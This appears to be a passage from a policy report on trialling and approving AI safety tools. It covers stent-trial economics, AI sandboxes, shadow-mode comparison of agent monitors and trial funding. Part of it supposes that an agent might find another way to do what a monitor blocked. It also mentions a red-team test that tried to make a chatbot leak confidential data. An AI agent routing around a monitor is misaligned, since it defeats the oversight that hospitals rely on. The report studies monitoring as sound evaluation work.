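| Months of trials beyond EU requirements | Average shortfall per stent |
|---|---|
| 0 | $560 |
| 6 | $429 |
| 12 | $348 |
| 18 | $292 |
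| 24 | $252 |

The first six months of extra trials reduce the shortfall by $131, and the last six by only $40. Each month of delay also harms patients, and eventually that harm outweighs the benefit of a longer trial. Grennan and Town put that point at 16 to 17 months beyond what Europe required. Trials of that length would have increased the total benefit to patients and makers in Europe by about 3–7%. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in the model.

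Accounting for what European doctors already learned from American trials cut the gain by more than half. The trial length that maximised total benefit also fell, to between 6 and 13 months. A country that recognises good foreign evidence can therefore require less domestic evidence, as long as testing continues elsewhere.

The model also supports the argument that vetting can increase adoption. In the model, about half as many patients would have received a stent if there had been no testing.

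European doctors learned practically nothing about stents from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient. If learning after approval could be as informative as a trial, at no extra cost, the total benefit would rise by 15–18%. That is an upper limit, since collecting good data costs money. These findings suggest that provisional approval, which lets people use a product early, has much less value if nobody records the results.

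The figure of 16 to 17 months shouldn't be applied to AI safety tools. All the stents had already passed a safety test, so the study can't show what happens without one. A stent also stays the same during its trial, whereas the attacks on a monitor may change completely in 16 months. The best trial length was also shorter when existing products were worse, because patients then gained more from early access. If most agent monitors now in use are poor, that is a reason to test a promising new one for less time.

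### Sandboxes and pilots for AI

Many governments have set up "sandboxes", in which companies test AI under supervision. According to IAPP's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*, a February 2025 report found 23 countries planning them. The EU's AI Act requires member states to create them, originally by August 2026. When a company completes its tests, the authority gives it a report, which certifiers should count in the company's favour. But these sandboxes are mainly for AI systems that companies want to sell, and no safety tool seems to have gained approval through one so far.

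Singapore comes closer to testing the tools. In early 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a government agency, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. One firm, Softserve, used historical records to test software that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital. Another tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential information.

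AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) concludes that nobody had suitable test data ready, so testers usually had to create cases for each application. Many also used AI models to judge the answers, which was fast but needed careful checking by people. However, the foundation didn't ask to see the test results, so it couldn't compare the testers or find out whose methods caught the most faults.

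The pilot became a permanent sandbox in July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study (OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). The results stay confidential, and participants get no certificate or promise from a regulator (AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*). By May 2026, testers had examined 30 applications from 14 sectors (AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*).

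The sandbox has led to a plan for approving testers. Participants in the pilot asked for an accreditation scheme, and Singapore announced one in May 2026. At least five of the firms that showed early interest had taken part in the pilot. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says accreditation will be free and last 12 months, after which firms must apply again and meet any new standards. The foundation expected to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026.

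A one-year term keeps up with changes in AI better than a five-year certificate. But a small firm will have to spend time applying every year, even without a fee.

The UK's 2025 roadmap includes an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) says the money will support research, prototypes and pilots, with a focus on highly capable AI systems. There seems to be no public list of funded tools yet, so outsiders cannot judge what the fund has tested. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, is also letting firms test AI in live conditions. The second group of firms began in April 2026, and the regulator plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027 (FCA, 2026).

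The nearest example of a tool moving from trial to use is an Australian questionnaire for assessing the risks of AI projects. Staff in 21 government agencies tried out a draft in late 2024, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) said it would use the findings to update the questionnaire. But the government was testing its own tool, so no outside toolmaker had to win approval.

No AI safety tool appears to have moved from provisional to full approval based on its trial results. The trial programmes are young, and most never offered an approval at the end. A toolmaker can finish a successful trial with a case study and some new contacts, but still have to apply for certification from the beginning.

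### Running a new tool beside the approved one

A hospital can test a new monitor in "shadow mode", without relying on it. The approved monitor continues to stop actions, while the new one receives the same actions and only records what it would have done. The hospital keeps any safe harbour that comes with the approved monitor.

To find out which monitor did better, staff need to examine only the actions on which the two disagreed, because the others count equally for both. Suppose agents take a million actions in a month. The approved monitor stops 400 and the new one would have stopped 500, with 350 actions in common. Staff then need to examine 200 actions, made up of 50 that only the approved monitor stopped and 150 that only the new one would have stopped.

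Suppose 100 of the 150 actions that only the new monitor flagged were really forbidden, and 10 of the 50 that only the approved monitor stopped were. The new monitor would have caught 90 more forbidden actions and raised 10 more false alarms, so most hospitals would probably prefer it.

In the earlier example, a limited trial led to 2.4 harms on average. A trial in shadow mode leads to almost none, so the hospital can include all its agents from the start. This gives a much larger sample, but only the forbidden actions in it help measure how often the new monitor misses one. If a million actions included only 30 forbidden ones and the monitor caught all 30, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10% by the 3/n rule.

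The comparison also can't reveal actions that both monitors missed. To test for these, the hospital can plant forbidden actions in a copy of its system and see which monitor detects them. Because the new monitor never stops anything, the trial doesn't show how agents, attackers or staff would react if it did. An agent might look for another way to do what the monitor had blocked. So the shadow trial should be followed by limited use, with the new monitor in control at a few hospitals and the approved one still running behind it.

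This approach suits filters and monitors, but not training methods or audits, which are much harder to run side by side.

### Who should pay for the trial

No single hospital has a good reason to pay for a trial that would help many. Suppose a trial costs £250,000, and 50 hospitals would otherwise spend £20,000 each on their own investigations. The trial would save the hospitals £750,000 in total, but each would do better to wait for another to pay.

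The maker could pay for the trial, since it gains most from a good result. But a small company may not have the money, and a company that pays has an interest in how the evaluator interprets the trial. In Singapore, the testers can charge, though some have worked for free to win customers. The foundation planned to cover part of the fees by paying the organisation that uses the AI.

NICE makes companies responsible for collecting their own data. By May 2025, a single round of public funding had supported seven projects. Lovell and colleagues point out that early use moves some of the financial risk from the company to patients, because the health service could have spent the money on other care. The hospital also can't recover what it spent on staff training and changes to computer systems if NICE later rejects the product.

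Splitting the cost according to who benefits would be reasonable. The maker could supply the monitor free during the trial and pay to install it. A public fund could pay for the hospital's extra work and an independent evaluator, on condition that the results are published, good or bad. At £250,000 per trial, Britain's £11 million fund could pay for 44.

The maker should also deposit enough money to remove the monitor if it fails. Shipowners with rejected ballast-water systems had to pay for replacements themselves, sometimes after the maker had gone out of business. A deposit would protect the hospital from that cost, which would also make it easier for the approver to reject the monitor.
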